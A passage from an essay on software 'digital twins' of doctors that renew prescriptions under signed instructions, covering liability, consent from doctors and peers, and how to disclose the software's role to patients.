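If the software renews a prescription under this instruction, a colleague can check whether the patient met the conditions without knowing what the doctor thinks. If the patient met them and still came to harm, the instruction may have been too loose, and the doctor is responsible for it. If the patient didn't meet them, the error was in the software or the records. This largely removes the trust problem, which therefore gives little reason to forbid such renewals.

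But software that follows this instruction is hardly a twin. It would send the Saturday patient, whose last kidney test was three years ago, to the colleague regardless of what the doctor used to do. Her past decisions matter only where the instruction leaves a choice, such as whether to supply tablets for 14 days or 30. If she widened the instruction to "renew whenever I would", the software would again depend on a prediction of her judgement that nobody can easily check. The ban on acting is therefore too broad where the doctor has given specific written instructions, but reasonable where she has given a general licence to do what she would do.

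The ban on impersonation passes the test because the delegate can do everything in the instruction without using the doctor's face, voice or signature, and the patient loses nothing by being told that software sent the message.

### Consent from the doctor and her peers

Someone can build a digital twin of a professional without her agreement. Think Global Health's *Protecting Physicians From AI Impostors* warns that doctors' online videos and photographs give anyone enough material to imitate their face, voice and style. Copying a doctor's clinical decisions requires records that her employer may hold, so she needs protection from her hospital as well as from strangers.

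Early evidence of what doctors want comes from 2023 interviews with ten physicians and three trainees at the University of Illinois. The interviewer showed them a video of an AI-generated character explaining a laboratory result and asked them to imagine it with their own face. Eleven were willing to have such a twin under certain conditions, but eight worried about it giving wrong information with their face, and seven suggested using somebody else's face or an invented one. Six said doctors should be responsible if legal problems arose, and six expected no legal problems as long as the content was vetted, patients saw a disclaimer and the twin made no medical decisions.

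The group was small, came from one institution and may have included mostly doctors who like new technology. They also imagined a twin that only explained things. Their willingness is therefore weak evidence of how doctors would respond to a delegate. Several set the condition that the twin make no medical decisions, which suggests that fewer would agree to a delegate.

A doctor's consent should name the tasks, the drugs, the dates and the software version, so that it lapses when any of them changes. It should also cover payment, because Cui and Xu report that some companies pay doctors a single fee and keep all later returns. She must be able to withdraw her consent, because a practice that keeps running her twin after she has moved to another hospital is using her judgement without letting her correct it. If her past decisions are only in the prompt, someone can delete them the same day.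 If developers fine-tuned a model on them, they may have to retrain the model or switch it off.

Her peers have a weaker claim because the twin doesn't act in their names. A doctor whose 200 decisions are among 50,000 has little influence on any renewal and no control over it, so she shouldn't be liable for it. She should still know that the practice is using her decisions and be able to object. Those decisions come with patients' records. According to Chambers, Chinese law requires separate consent to process health information, but 姚 reports that the authorities still need to define how much data developers may collect for doctor twins, how patients should authorise it and how to anonymise it.

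### What to tell the patient

Wang doubts that a standard disclaimer can outweigh the experience of "seeing a doctor", especially when the software uses the doctor's photograph and voice. A delegate should therefore use neither. Wang also notes that an app without advertisements can still steer patients towards pharmacies and insurers in the same group, so the patient should know who profits from a recommendation.

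Andersson and Elmqvist think even a clear AI label gives too little information. They want a twin to distinguish what the person wrote from what the software inferred, and to show the source where there is one. For the renewal, the message might read: "Software renewed your tablets for 30 days under an instruction Dr Lee signed on Friday. No doctor has checked this. Reply DOCTOR to speak to the one on call." The patient's consent means much more if someone answers his reply.

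If he comes to harm, the practice owes him a fuller explanation, because it chose to use the delegate and holds the log. "Renew, 94%" is a prediction and gives him no reason for the decision. A language model can write a plausible reason afterwards, but that reason may not be what produced the decision. The practice should be able to show him which facts the software had, which condition in the instruction he met and who reviewed the case later. These records also help the practice, since disputes in China depend largely on documentation such as prescription trails, consent records and software logs, according to Chambers.

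The doctor should talk to him as well, even if a court would never blame her. She didn't renew his tablets herself, so she can't explain that decision, but she can tell him why she let software make it and whether she will do so again next weekend.
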